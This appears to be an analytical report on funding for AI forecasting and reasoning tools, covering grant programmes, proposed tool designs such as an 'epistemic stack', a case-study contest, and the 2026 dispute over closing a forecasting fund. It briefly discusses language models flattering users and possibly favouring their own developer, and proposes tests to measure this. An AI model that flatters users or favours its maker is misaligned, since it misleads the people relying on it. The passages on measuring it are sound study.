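Coefficient Giving was willing to leave fixing gross errors to the AI companies. It expected them to make their models better at searching, reasoning and learning new jobs, since they work mainly on tasks that are easy to measure and commercially valuable. It intended its grants for work that falls outside that focus.

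Flattery is the clearest case of a fault that general progress won't fix. Coefficient Giving points out that mild flattery often makes users happier, so a company that listens to its users has a reason to keep it. A grant for measuring flattery is therefore unlikely to duplicate work a company is already doing.

For forecasting, the same reasoning leads to a different answer, because good forecasts make money. In 2026 Alexander met a start-up founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his system was beating the stock market by 25%. Coefficient Giving had anticipated much of this. It pointed to evidence that forecasts improve as companies use more computation to train their models, and thought leading models might match superforecasters before 2030 without special tuning. It expected most grants to go to forecasting, so the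 money would go where it was most confident and where others had the most reason to spend.

One defence of the funding is that private forecasters may become excellent without officials ever seeing their forecasts. A trader who can foresee a coup has good reason to keep quiet about it, and there is little money in telling a minister what a carbon tax will do. This argument supports paying for decomposers, rationale writers and tests of relevance. It gives much weaker support to funding general-purpose AI forecasters, which were first on the list.

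### Whether the grants would speed up AI

Coefficient Giving named two ways its grants might do harm. They could produce data that helps companies train more capable models, or encourage companies to compete on benchmarks and so improve their models generally. It replied that the sums were modest, that the grants focused on downstream tasks, and that it had drawn the scope of the call to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

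The modest sums prove little, since a smaller budget also reduces the benefit, and they may not even keep the harm small. A dataset's cost is a poor guide to its effect, because anyone can copy the dataset. If a $300,000 grant pays for a question generator that ten companies would each have spent $300,000 to build, it saves them $3 million. Coefficient Giving was itself counting on small grants having large effects. It hoped that public scores, updated for each new model, would start a "race to the top" among AI developers. If a small grant can change what the largest companies train for, it can also change it for the worse.

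The point about downstream tasks is better, though it fits some of the projects more than others. It fits a fact tracer, which gives an existing model a narrow job. But the call also asked for automatically generated questions to train AI forecasters, and those are training data. A company can have its model answer thousands of them and reward it for a low Brier score. To earn the reward, the model has to search well, weigh conflicting evidence and estimate how sure to be, which are useful skills for many other tasks. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench can also be used for training once the answers to a round are known.

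Coefficient Giving would welcome some of the spillover, such as the better calibration that Chandak and colleagues found, because it considers calibration central to reducing catastrophic risk. But in making its case, it does not estimate whether the same training also makes a model better at AI research, a question that matters far more to the argument.

It is unclear what the exclusion of agentic abilities rules out. An AI forecaster is an agent, since it decides for itself what to search for and read next. The question writers that FutureSearch built with Coefficient Giving's support were agents too. Taken literally, the exclusion would rule out much of the call's own list. Coefficient Giving probably meant that it would use agents companies had already built but not pay to make them more independent. That distinction is reasonable, but each grantmaker has to use judgment in applying it.

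Deceptive ability is harder to keep out, because several of the tools use skills that a deceiver also needs. Coefficient Giving hoped that rationale writers would tailor explanations to decision-makers with different backgrounds. A system that can predict which reasons will convince a particular minister can also use those reasons to support a false conclusion. An argument analyser that strengthens arguments will also strengthen bad ones. Testing whether models can spot misleading texts requires a collection of convincing examples, which a developer could use to train a model to write more.

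The reply is therefore most convincing for measuring flattery and consistency. A test for flattery comes close to what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt asked for, a target that improves one quality and little else. The reply is least convincing for forecasting questions and benchmarks, because they train general skills and companies already want them.

### The free-speech programme

Cosmos and FIRE worry mainly about AI as a "shadow censor" that hides dissenting views through secret rankings, avoids topics for fear of lawsuits, and flatters people until they stop asking why. Their proposed remedy is AI that argues back. Their announcement hardly mentions pandemics or runaway AI. Grantees must publish their code, and part of the $1 million comes as computing credits from Prime Intellect, a company that promotes decentralised AI.

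The programme asks builders to turn philosophy into software. It draws on Socratic questioning and on "Mill's Trident", a name for John Stuart Mill's case for hearing people one disagrees with: they may be right or partly right, and even if they are wrong, answering them keeps people from holding the truth merely out of habit. The suggested projects include an AI that challenges its user's assumptions, an arena where models debate and a live audience scores them, and a public record of an AI's answers that nobody can alter.

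Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, among the first winners. Amin's Argument Debugger finds gaps in reasoning and suggests repairs, so it is nearly the argument analyser that Coefficient Giving asked for, funded with no more than a tenth of Coefficient's usual minimum grant. Steve Rathje, a winner in the second round, set out to build an AI that doesn't flatter people but that they still enjoy using. If that works, it weakens the claim that the market will always favour flattery. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* reports more than 100 projects by the second round. Cosmos Institute's *announcing 80 new cosmos grantees* describes a later round that also covered human autonomy. In one project from that round, AI delegates negotiate how to divide a real fund, similar to an idea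 Vaintrob had sketched for treaties.

The two philosophies disagree about whether an AI tool should give verdicts. Coefficient Giving would pay for a fact-checker that rules on whether a claim has support, provided that the checker is accurate. People who fear a censor will ask who decides what counts as accurate, and would prefer a tool that raises objections and leaves the judgement to the reader. That protects readers from a biased fact-checker, but it doesn't by itself bring them closer to the truth. An AI that always argues the other side will argue that smoking is harmless, and may leave some people less well informed. An audience that scores debates rewards the arguments that persuade it, whether or not they are true. Finding out whether such tools help would require the sort of experiment that Coefficient Giving calls a test of informativeness.

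### The people behind the programmes

The same people were involved in several of these documents, and the overlap is openly acknowledged. Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto wrote most of Open Philanthropy's call, with what they call substantial input from Lukas Finnveden, whose 2024 essay had argued for this kind of spending. They also thank Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's March 2025 paper with Vaintrob and was supported in that work by the Future of Life Foundation.

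Others on the list of thanks run organisations in the field, including Ozzie Gooen, Ezra Karger of ForecastBench and Deger Turan of Metaculus. The call gives SquiggleAI, a program from Gooen's institute, as an example of a model builder. Applicants seeking money for a new accuracy benchmark had to show that it would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus benchmark or FutureSearch's Bench to the Future. Open Philanthropy had funded all three groups. That may simply reflect who had done the best work, since few others were working on the problem in 2024. Still, newcomers had to improve on benchmarks that the funder had already paid for, under rules that people from two of the groups had commented on.

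The fellowship also has ties to other people and groups in the field. Young thanks Turan and Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, for advice on the note writer. The Future of Life Foundation funded the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, as did Cosmos and FIRE, which have a rival philosophy. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who asked whether anybody was working on scenario planning was referred to Deep Future. In another exchange there, one of Forethought's contributors called Brander a "(peripheral) colleague".

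None of this is improper, and people in a field this small can be expected to know one another. But when Finnveden, Forethought, the foundation and Open Philanthropy all recommend fact-checkers and forecasting tools, their agreement counts for much less than agreement among four independent groups would. Support from one of them also gives an outsider little evidence of a project's quality if its makers had already been talking to the others. Adoption by users who had never heard of any of these people would be better evidence.

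## December 2025 to autumn 2026: the tools the programmes want built

After the fellowship ended in October 2025, people in and around the foundation began publishing designs that outsiders could build from. In December, Oliver Sourbut, Ben Goldhaber and colleagues, who worked at the Future of Life Foundation but wrote in a personal capacity, described a "full epistemic stack". Forethought's first set of design sketches is dated 25 December, and an overview of nineteen tools followed on 5 February 2026. In June the foundation offered prizes for working parts of the stack.

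### The full epistemic stack

Programmers use "stack" for a set of programs in which each layer builds on the one beneath. The epistemic stack would record where claims come from, how they support or contradict one another, and what people have concluded about them. Someone reading a news article or a chatbot's answer could follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and see the best replies to it. Sourbut and Goldhaber expect that most of the time people won't check. They hope it will be enough for everyone to know that checking is easy and that other people's AI assistants can do it.

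A fact tracer already does much of this, but only for one person on one occasion. The stack would save the result in a shared format so that the next person, or their AI, could build on it.

The lowest layer, ingestion, collects observations, data and documents and labels each with its origin. Few people can measure Hawaii's climate themselves, so they rely on someone else's word, and the label shows whose. The label should carry more proof when the stakes are higher. Often a speaker with a reputation to lose is enough, but a camera could also sign its photographs cryptographically. The designers think proving that important items are genuine will be easier than detecting fakes.

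The structure layer records how claims relate to each other. It covers inference, meaning the evidence and reasoning that led to a claim, and discourse, meaning who has objected, what others replied and which gaps remain. Scientific citations already do some of this, but a citation may point to a whole book in support of a single sentence. Sourbut and Goldhaber see promise in "nanopublications", single scientific claims published with their sources in machine-readable form. They also expect people who disagree about a conclusion to find it much easier to agree on the state of the argument.

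Only the top layer, assessment, deals with what to believe, and the designers deliberately leave it flexible. They think some earlier tools failed to spread because users had to give explicit probabilities or follow rules that ignored context. Each application weighs the evidence in its own way, so two applications can share the same records even if one rates a newspaper as reliable and the other rates it as unreliable.

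### One claim, layer by layer

The debate over the origin of COVID-19 shows what this would involve. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, the founder of Rootclaim, which estimates probabilities for disputed questions, debated Peter Miller with $100,000 at stake. Wilf argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and Miller that it had jumped naturally from animals to people. *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on the debate, reports Miller's opening argument that the first five patients officials confirmed were all vendors at the Wuhan wet market, as were 20 of the next 40.

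Suppose someone meets that claim in an article. At the ingestion layer, a program records the speaker, the session and the point in the video, and notes that the words are Alexander's summary, not a transcript. Then it looks for the same claim elsewhere. *Lineage a*, a page on a wiki about the blog, quotes Alexander as saying that half of the first 40 cases had market connections and that the first case, a vendor, dates from 11 December. The two versions are similar, but Miller's works out at 25 of the first 45 cases, or 56%, and Alexander's at 20 of 40. Also, someone with a market "connection" could be a customer, whereas a vendor works there. A program that merged the two versions would lose details that may matter to a later argument.

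At the structure layer, the program works out what the claim rests on and what people use it to support:

- The claim rests on official records of early cases.
- Miller's side offers it as evidence that the pandemic began at the market.
- The step between the two needs a further premise, that the search for cases did not favour people with links to the market.

The last item is the hard one to extract because the original sentence doesn't contain it. A person who knows epidemiology fills it in without noticing.

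The discourse part then adds the argument over that premise. If officials looked for patients around the market, they would find patients with market links. Alexander replies that the authorities began deliberately looking for such links only on 30 December, too late to affect the earliest cases, though he adds that this rules out only that one source of bias. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten raised a different problem. Investigators first dated the earliest case to 1 December, and more tracing usually moves that date back, but here it moved forward to 10 December. The program should flag the open question about an earlier patient, and also the commenter's one-day disagreement with Alexander about the vendor's date.

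Assessment turns this into a belief. Say that if the pandemic began at the market, there was a 50% chance of seeing so many market cases among the earliest. If it began in a laboratory and the search for cases was fair, the chance was 1%. If the search was biased towards the market, a leak would have produced the same records with a chance of 25%. (All three numbers are invented.) For a reader who puts the probability of a biased search at b, the evidence favours the market by a factor of

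0.5 / (0.01 × (1 − b) + 0.25 × b)

The factor is 50 when b is zero, about 23 when b is 5%, and only about 9 when b is 20%. Two people can therefore agree on every record in the lower layers and still disagree fivefold about what the cases prove. A tool can help by showing them that they disagree about b, which gives them something specific to look up.

A tool could also catch double counting. Someone who treats the first five vendors as five independent clues, each favouring the market by 3 to 1, gets 3^5, or 243 to 1. If the vendors caught the virus from one another, the five together provide little more evidence than one.

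Mistakes of this kind may help explain why the Bayesian analyses in the case disagreed so widely. Such analyses multiply the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and Sourbut and Jacobson report that six of them spanned 23 orders of magnitude on the same question. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander corrected himself about some very extreme odds that Miller had given, which turned out to be entirely trolling. Many readers had held them against Miller. A shared record would keep the correction attached to the number.

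The dispute continued after the judges ruled for a natural origin. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a later paper by the economist Andrew Levin, which splits the evidence into four components. Levin compares the leak of a chimera, a virus assembled from parts of others, with a natural virus that passed from a wild mammal. The leak of a natural virus collected by researchers fits neither description, so Levin's odds do not answer quite the same question as the debate. If the paper's data on time and place include the early market cases, it also isn't independent of Miller's argument. A living record that included the paper would need to flag both points.

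### Weak points in the stack

Forethought sketched a very similar system, which it calls provenance tracing, and saw no obvious technical obstacle to building it, but warned that errors build up when a language model works on the output of earlier runs. If each step in a trace is right 95% of the time, a five-step trace is entirely right about 77% of the time, and a ten-step trace about 60%. Having people check the links would help, and each link is quick to check.

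The two designs differ in where they judge reliability. Forethought's version would calculate a reliability score for each source and pass the scores along the chain of citations, marking down circular citations and conflicts of interest. Sourbut and Goldhaber would leave these judgements to the applications built on the database. Their choice seems safer for a shared record, because a dispute over one score need not involve the whole database.

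It doesn't remove politics. A reader of the plan warned that projects to improve public reasoning have usually ended up serving somebody's agenda, and that Wikipedia inherits the biases of the sources it counts as reliable. People can be just as selective about which claims and objections they enter. Sourbut and Goldhaber suggest two options but haven't chosen between them. Institutions like public libraries could each maintain the record on certain topics and be open to criticism, or anyone could contribute to a system whose contents are filtered later.

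### Forethought's nineteen tools

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) groups the tools into five sets.

| Set | Tools |
|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything, rhetoric highlighting, reliability tracking, epistemic virtue tests, provenance tracing |
| Angels-on-the-shoulder | Aligned recommender systems, personalised learning, deep briefing, reflection scaffolding, guardian angels |
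| Strategic awareness | Ambient superforecasting, scenario planning on tap, automated OSINT |
| Coordination | Fast facilitation, automated negotiation, a "magic network" that introduces people to one another |
| Assurance and privacy | Very easy arbitration, confidential monitoring, structured transparency |

Several of the tools were already familiar. The superforecaster is an AI forecaster as easy to use as a search engine, and the scenario planner is similar to Deep Future but larger. Confidential monitoring includes the AI arms inspector that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had proposed.

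The labels changed as the series went on. The copy of *Design sketches for a more sensible world* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, has a set called "defense-favoured coordination tech", and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers tools for negotiating in groups and for sharing secrets with a trusted intermediary. Forethought chose the name because it thinks speeding up coordination in general is risky. It expects a good version of each tool to exist, but isn't yet confident which parts of the field are best to develop.

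### Reliability tracking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics includes a design for a browser widget that shows how reliable a public figure has been. The program samples claims from everything the person has said in public, dates them and sorts them into factual statements, predictions and promises. A language model checks the factual statements against primary sources, the predictions against what happened and the promises against what the person did. The reader gets a separate rating for each type, perhaps with a note that the person is reliable on interest rates but always overpromises on taxes, and can click through to the individual judgements.

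Forethought considers this more or less feasible now, for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person. That is too much for one curious reader but trivial if thousands share the result. The first users are likely to be finance companies that trade on company announcements, or people who often argue about technology online.

A score based only on the share of predictions that come true would be easy to game. Suppose one pundit makes 100 predictions that everybody already thought 95% likely, and 95 come true. Another makes 100 predictions that people had given a 30% chance, and 50 come true. The first pundit scores higher despite having told people nothing new. To address this, Forethought proposes also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Where a prediction market exists, it would be stricter to score each prediction against the market price on the day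 it was made.

Sampling adds noise. If the program checks 100 claims from each of two politicians and finds 80 true for one and 75 for the other, the gap is smaller than its standard error of about six points. An accurate widget would have to show that the two scores are statistically indistinguishable, which would make it less interesting.

Contested subjects are harder still. Forethought suggests marking them as controversial or letting users choose which sources to trust. If users choose, a reader who trusts only one party's newspapers will see the other party's politicians rated as dishonest. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the ratings, build rival trackers and perhaps sue, and it considers an open method essential.

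### Rhetoric highlighting

This tool would underline sentences that persuade by misleading, such as one that exaggerates a cited study. It would break the text into claims, fetch the passages behind the citations, run a classifier for each type of misleading technique, and select the few problems worth showing. Peer reviewers, legislative staff and journalists are the obvious users. Forethought thinks writers might want it even more, as a plugin that warns them of problems before an editor finds them.

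The cost explains why nobody runs it on everything. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. Five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) come to 3 million tokens an hour, which Forethought prices at a dollar to hundreds of dollars. At $10 per million tokens, checking an hour's reading would cost $30. Checking a single page would cost $1, or a hundredth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people shared the result. So the tool makes more sense for a newspaper or a browser company than for an individual.

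Its main limitation is that it judges how an argument is made rather than whether it is true. Emotional language about a famine may be accurate, and a false statistic in a calm report contains no rhetoric to highlight. The most useful component is probably the narrowest, a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. A user can see the passage and the claim side by side and decide in seconds whether they match.

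### Testing the models themselves

All of these tools run on commercial language models, so a bias in the model can affect every rating and highlight. Forethought therefore wants public tests of what it calls epistemic virtue. A reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter described such tests as a possible foundation for other epistemic tools.

The simplest is a flip test. The tester writes a story in which a company conceals a safety problem and asks the model how badly the company behaved. Then the tester changes only the company's name, sometimes to the model's own developer, and asks again. If the model is consistently kinder to its developer over hundreds of pairs, it is biased. To test for flattery, the tester changes the user's opinion instead.

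These tests rely on the swapped detail carrying no information, but sometimes it does. If a company has a long history of hiding accidents, a judge might reasonably think worse of it in ambiguous cases. A model should take disagreement about a kidney disease more seriously from a user who says she is a kidney specialist than from a stranger. Testers can avoid this problem by using invented companies and users with no expertise, but tests with invented companies can't detect loyalty to a real developer.

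Forethought would also score calibration, and it would score clarity so that a model can't avoid losing points by hedging everything. To count as thorough, a search would need broad coverage and a summary would need balance. The most original item is "pedantic mode", in which a program lists every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model's answer and checks each against sources. An answer loses points if a reasonable person could take it to mean something false, even if it is defensible when read literally.

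The output is a regularly updated league table for journalists and a target for developers. Giving developers a target is risky because companies train towards whatever a well-known test measures, so Forethought would change the methods from time to time. A good test of flattery could be built straight away, and even an imperfect one would be an improvement where nobody is measuring anything.

### Angels on the shoulder

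Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder" describes tools that help one person make a decision. One of them, deep briefing, is the closest to the AI adviser for ministers. The user describes the decision, and the program reads the relevant emails and documents, finds precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they have, and tests the options for weaknesses. It returns a short brief with confidence levels marked, and expands any part on request.

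Forethought suggests starting with decisions that many people face in similar form, such as which second-hand car to buy. One obstacle is that much of what matters to a decision is never written down. The other is that models give good standard advice in standard situations but are less reliable in unusual cases, which include most of a minister's decisions.

A guardian angel is a program that runs without being asked. It watches a user's messages, documents and calendar, processing them on the user's own device as far as possible. When it detects a likely mistake, or signs that the user is tired or angry, it can do nothing, show a discreet mark, ask a question or give a full warning. With the user's permission, it might alert someone else. A first version could be an email plugin that suggests waiting an hour before sending an angry reply.

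False alarms could make the program unusable. Suppose one email in 200 contains a real mistake, and the program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 1,000 emails it will catch four or five mistakes and raise about 50 false alarms, so 8% of its warnings will be right. Most people would soon turn it off. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% instead of 5%, nearly half its warnings would be right. Forethought therefore thinks these tools need high reliability before there is any demand for them, and that for now it may be better to build components and wait.

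It also warns about "fallen angels", similar tools that manipulate or constrain people. A program that knows when its user is tired and what persuades them would be very useful to an advertiser. Even a tool that works as promised can do harm, because people sometimes make bad decisions that they fully endorse. Forethought still thinks the world is better off overall when people decide well by their own standards.

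Forethought suggests several advantages such products might have over an ordinary chatbot, such as training on the methods of professional coaches, but it allows that there may be none. In that case, it says, the best approach would be to persuade the chatbot companies to do this well. Link 2 would then have failed for the separate product.

### Automated OSINT

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis based on information that anyone can get, such as company accounts, satellite pictures and public speeches. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describes an OSINT tool that lets a user click on a news story and get about a page on what may lie behind it. If a chipmaker announces that it supports export controls, the tool looks up the company's sales by country, its rivals' sales and its earlier statements. The tool might suggest that the controls would hurt competitors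 more, that the company wants a government contract, or that the company expects the rules anyway, with evidence for each.

Governments, companies and newsrooms are the likely users, since the tool would need a lot of computing power and time. The public would benefit indirectly, through better journalism. Forethought believes even a basic version could improve on news coverage that ignores motives.

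Plausible theories are easy to produce, though, and it may be impossible to tell from public sources which one is correct. Forethought would make the program turn its theories into forecasts that can be scored, and publish where the program does badly. It concedes that states with secret information would also gain from the tool, and that the richest users could buy the deepest analysis. It guesses, without much confidence, that the overall effect would be positive.

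One project on its list would resolve public disputes by calculation. If a company blames a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blame an insider, the program might put the chances at 23% and 77%, show the evidence and let readers enter their own starting assumptions. The COVID analyses are a warning, because careful people did that calculation by hand and their results differed by a factor of 10^23. The project is also close to the kind of explicit scoring that Sourbut and Goldhaber think has kept earlier tools from spreading, although letting readers change the assumptions makes it somewhat less rigid.

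### The Epistemic Case Study Competition

Forethought offered no money with its sketches, whereas the foundation ran a $200,000 competition, which Sourbut and Jacobson announced on 4 June 2026. Entrants had to work on three cases that the foundation chose because they are hard in different ways.

The COVID debate is openly contested and unusually well documented, with videos, written decisions and long comment threads. Its two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, did about 100 hours of work, for which each received $5,000. Rootclaim has complained that the live format favoured whoever had memorised more. A good tool would let people reach an informed view without 100 hours of work or a strong memory.

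The question of whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth is practically closed. The task is to show, in terms an outsider can follow, which pieces of physics the safety argument depends on and which of them are weakest. This question is a useful check on the COVID case because a program built to find disagreement might make a settled question look open.

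The last case is whether eggs are good to eat. The question doesn't specify for whom, in what quantity or compared with what, so much of the work is deciding what to ask. Sourbut and Jacobson chose it as typical of a huge number of everyday questions. The judges would also test entries on other difficult cases, so a tool that worked only on the named cases would do badly.

An entry could be a working program, a written procedure for people and AI to follow together, or a shared format for linking investigations. The foundation would also consider a comparison of existing methods or a critique with counterexamples, though it thought these unlikely to win the largest prizes. The judges cared most about four things:

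- whether the entry would help someone reason better about the case
- whether it would work on other subjects
- whether it would improve with better AI or more computing power
- whether different teams could build on each other's work

The third applies the bitter lesson to awarding prizes. The fourth is the hardest to test in a contest, because each team has reason to work alone. None of the four requires evidence that users end up with more accurate beliefs. Such evidence would have been difficult to demand with the COVID question unresolved and 45 days between the announcement and the deadline. Even without that requirement, a commenter on the version FLF posted on the forum LessWrong, who had done literature research with language models, thought the 19 July deadline was too early.

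The results were public by November. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) describes an award of $5,000 in the "Promising" category. Bruce Lewis's website, HowTruthful, shows a single statement with a five-point scale for how true it is, and the arguments for and against it below. Each argument has its own page with further arguments, so a reader can keep following them until they reach one they feel able to judge.

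Lewis had refused to add AI, believing that people should decide for themselves what is true. The contest's distinction between structure and assessment changed Lewis's mind. In the entry, an AI agent reads a document or watches a YouTube video and splits it into statements that make sense on their own. It links each statement from a video to the moment somebody said it, while people still do all the rating.

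The judges' published comment was mostly about the interface, which they disagreed about, as they evidently did about other entries' interfaces. Some found its minimalism charming. They thought a stronger system behind it could turn a personal tool into one that many people share. So the entry did well at letting one person examine an argument and less well at letting people build on each other's work, which is what separates the stack from an ordinary research assistant. Lewis has since made it possible to publish a whole tree of arguments with one click.

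About 200 people joined the contest's discussion group, and some were still improving their tools in November. That is a decent number of builders for a new field, but it is little evidence of how many people want to use the tools.

### Who would want to check

The stack, the sketches and the competition all require that users can trace a claim to its source, that outsiders can inspect and dispute the method, and that the result stays usable when the underlying model changes. Sourbut and Goldhaber say the power is in the process, not in the AI. Open audit is also one proposed remedy for trust lock-in.

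These projects don't depend on any one model, which gives them some protection against the bitter lesson, but less than it seems. A better model may be able to rebuild a whole citation map in minutes, and the old map would then save only computing time. Only the parts that no model can regenerate will last, such as a signature made when a photograph was taken, or a record of who withdrew a claim and when.

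The larger problem is that people must want to check. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what speakers dare to say, and a little arithmetic shows how much use that needs. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of some kind from a misleading claim and would lose 50 if the whole audience saw it exposed. If the tool catches 90% of such claims, and a share s of the audience sees its warnings, the claim stops paying only when

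0.9 × s × 50 > 10

so s has to be above 22%. A browser extension that one voter in a hundred installs would cost the politician less than half a point.

Forethought knows that most people won't go looking for these tools. It wants platforms to build them in, as X did with Community Notes, or experts to use them in work that reaches everyone else, much as satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the satellite data. Both routes depend on a few organisations, and someone inside each must risk their own reputation and budget to adopt the tool. X was willing to adopt one, but a platform that earns money from the time people spend scrolling has less reason to interrupt them.

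Sourbut and Goldhaber keep a long list of earlier projects that were too ambitious or came too soon. They think distribution is probably the biggest challenge. The only customer they can promise is the foundation, which hopes to use the winning tools to decide how it spends millions of dollars a year. Forethought sees a further difficulty with the reflection tools, which is that the people who would gain most from them are often too sure of their views to try one. It thinks this could matter most among decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

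## Spring 2026: the closing of the forecasting fund and the dispute over its results

Forecasting received money earlier than the other tools, and much more of it, so its record is the best available evidence on whether powerful people will use such tools. In spring 2026 the largest charitable funder of forecasting closed its forecasting programme, and forecasters, grantmakers and critics argued in public about what the money had achieved.

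### What Coefficient Giving did

Coefficient Giving stopped taking proposals for AI forecasting and reasoning tools on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, it announced in a note added to the call that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which was behind the call. It would still evaluate the proposals it had, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund ended on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

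Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, which was not part of a general cut. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, and its chief executive wrote that it aimed to grow significantly again in 2026 (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

One participant in the later argument put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which would be about 1.6% of the organisation's giving that year. The $8–10 million planned for the call would have been more than half that amount. Much of the earlier money had gone to a few organisations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists five grants to Metaculus totalling about $11.9 million, nearly all of it for developing the platform. One of the five, for $532,400, came from the AI risk budget, so forecasting had received money from other programmes before.

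Coefficient Giving mentions no grants from the call in its regular updates up to autumn 2026. It does report the results of another call, for projects that help people into high-impact careers, which had so many good applicants that it awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations, far more than it had planned. It may have made forecasting grants without announcing them, but there is little public information so far about what the forecasting call paid for or whether it worked.

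### The case for stopping

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued that forecasting isn't useful and that effective altruists should stop funding it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and much of forecasting's charitable funding comes from it. Abramovitch would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. For about a year he was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, and he also made a five-figure sum on Polymarket.

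Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on forecasting. His estimate is rough and he gives no full breakdown, but he names grants in the tens of millions to the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year to Metaculus. He expected visible results for that much money. The charity that hands out malaria nets can point to about 200,000 lives saved, and animal-welfare campaigners to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. He knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

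He thought the forecasters should have started from a problem. Instead, they had a tool and looked for problems it might solve, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He also argued that if forecasts were valuable, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they kept paying for platforms, which investors were already funding. Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions, and by his estimate people now trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, with trades on things like a basketball player's points or the price of bitcoin five minutes from now.

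Abramovitch attributed the continued funding to culture. Some people enjoy forecasting, and can spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they have slightly improved the world's reasoning. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are useless, since people also enjoy plenty of useful work.

His strongest argument concerns "hits-based giving", which means backing many unlikely projects in the hope that one succeeds on a very large scale. A funder that gives this way has to expect most grants to fail, but it also has to stop at some point if none succeed. Otherwise, no amount of failure could count against a field.

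### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

Josh Rosenberg, who co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Philip Tetlock and others and now runs it, replied at length. He acknowledged that his job gave him a stake in the matter, and Abramovitch told him to assume that he was overrating forecasting because of his job. Rosenberg shared many of the concerns, but he thought serious efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers had begun only in the last few years. His institute was little more than three years old.

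Some of Rosenberg's examples of influence are private. The institute has informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more dangerous. It has also advised senior US national security officials, some of whom took an interest when ForecastBench suggested that AI would soon match top human forecasters. He said he could not share the details.

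The second group is public and mostly shows that people have read the work. The International AI Safety Report, *The New York Times* and *The Economist* have cited it. The institute has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, the agency Finnveden had in mind as a model for a public adviser on AI. Citations and presentations are a step towards link 4, but they don't show whether any decision changed.

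Only one of his examples can be traced from forecast to decision in public sources. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risk, in which forecasters predicted that AI models would soon get top marks on most existing tests. The tournament also found that progress on those tests would do little to settle the forecasters' disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says he was told that these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests, and the published call cites the tournament. This looks like a sensible decision that a forecast helped to bring about. However, Coefficient Giving was the institute's own funder and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, had awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the tournament, so it probably needed less persuading than most readers.

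The more successes have to stay secret, the less a lack of public ones counts against forecasting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a funder starts with even odds that forecasting is a good bet, where each large grant has a 10% chance of a clear success, or a bad bet that never succeeds. Twenty grants then produce no visible success. If all successes are public, a good bet would produce that record about 12% of the time (0.9^20) and a bad bet always would, so the probability that forecasting is a good bet falls from 50% to 11%. If three in four successes have to stay secret, each grant has only a 2.5% chance of a visible success. A good bet would then produce the same record 60% of the time (0.975^20), and the probability falls only to 38%.

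So secrecy can explain much of the missing evidence, though the probability still goes down. It also makes outsiders rely on the funders, because the institute shares its confidential case studies mainly with them.

Rosenberg wanted people to compare his institute with think tanks and public data sources such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to trace. He had been disappointed by most attempts to measure what such organisations achieve, and wanted his own to do better. The comparison explains why there is little evidence of the institute's impact, but it is not itself evidence of impact. He also argued that donors and governments are spending billions on AI policy, so if forecasts change people's views on it at all, they seem well worth a very small fraction of that money.

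One critic noticed that little of the reply would be left without the parts about AI. If so, the critic said, forecasting belongs to AI safety and should compete with everything else in that field, which is a harder test. Rosenberg broadly agreed. Coefficient Giving is doing something similar by sending some forecasting grants through an AI fund. Another commenter welcomed that, assuming the grants would now face the same criteria as the rest of the fund's work.

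Another critic questioned whether the institute's influence was good, arguing that the AI companies' scaling policies are poor or ignored, and that superforecasters' advice may have weakened them because superforecasters give such a low probability to AI wiping out humanity. Rosenberg answered that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both groups' estimates could be too low.

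He himself conceded that superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated AI progress, and that forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, which frequently don't exist. He also acknowledged that too few of the experts in his studies expected AI to transform the world for a proper contest between the two schools of thought. He wrote that the impact of forecasting had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for, and that he was unsure whether it would be enough in future.

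### What the money was buying

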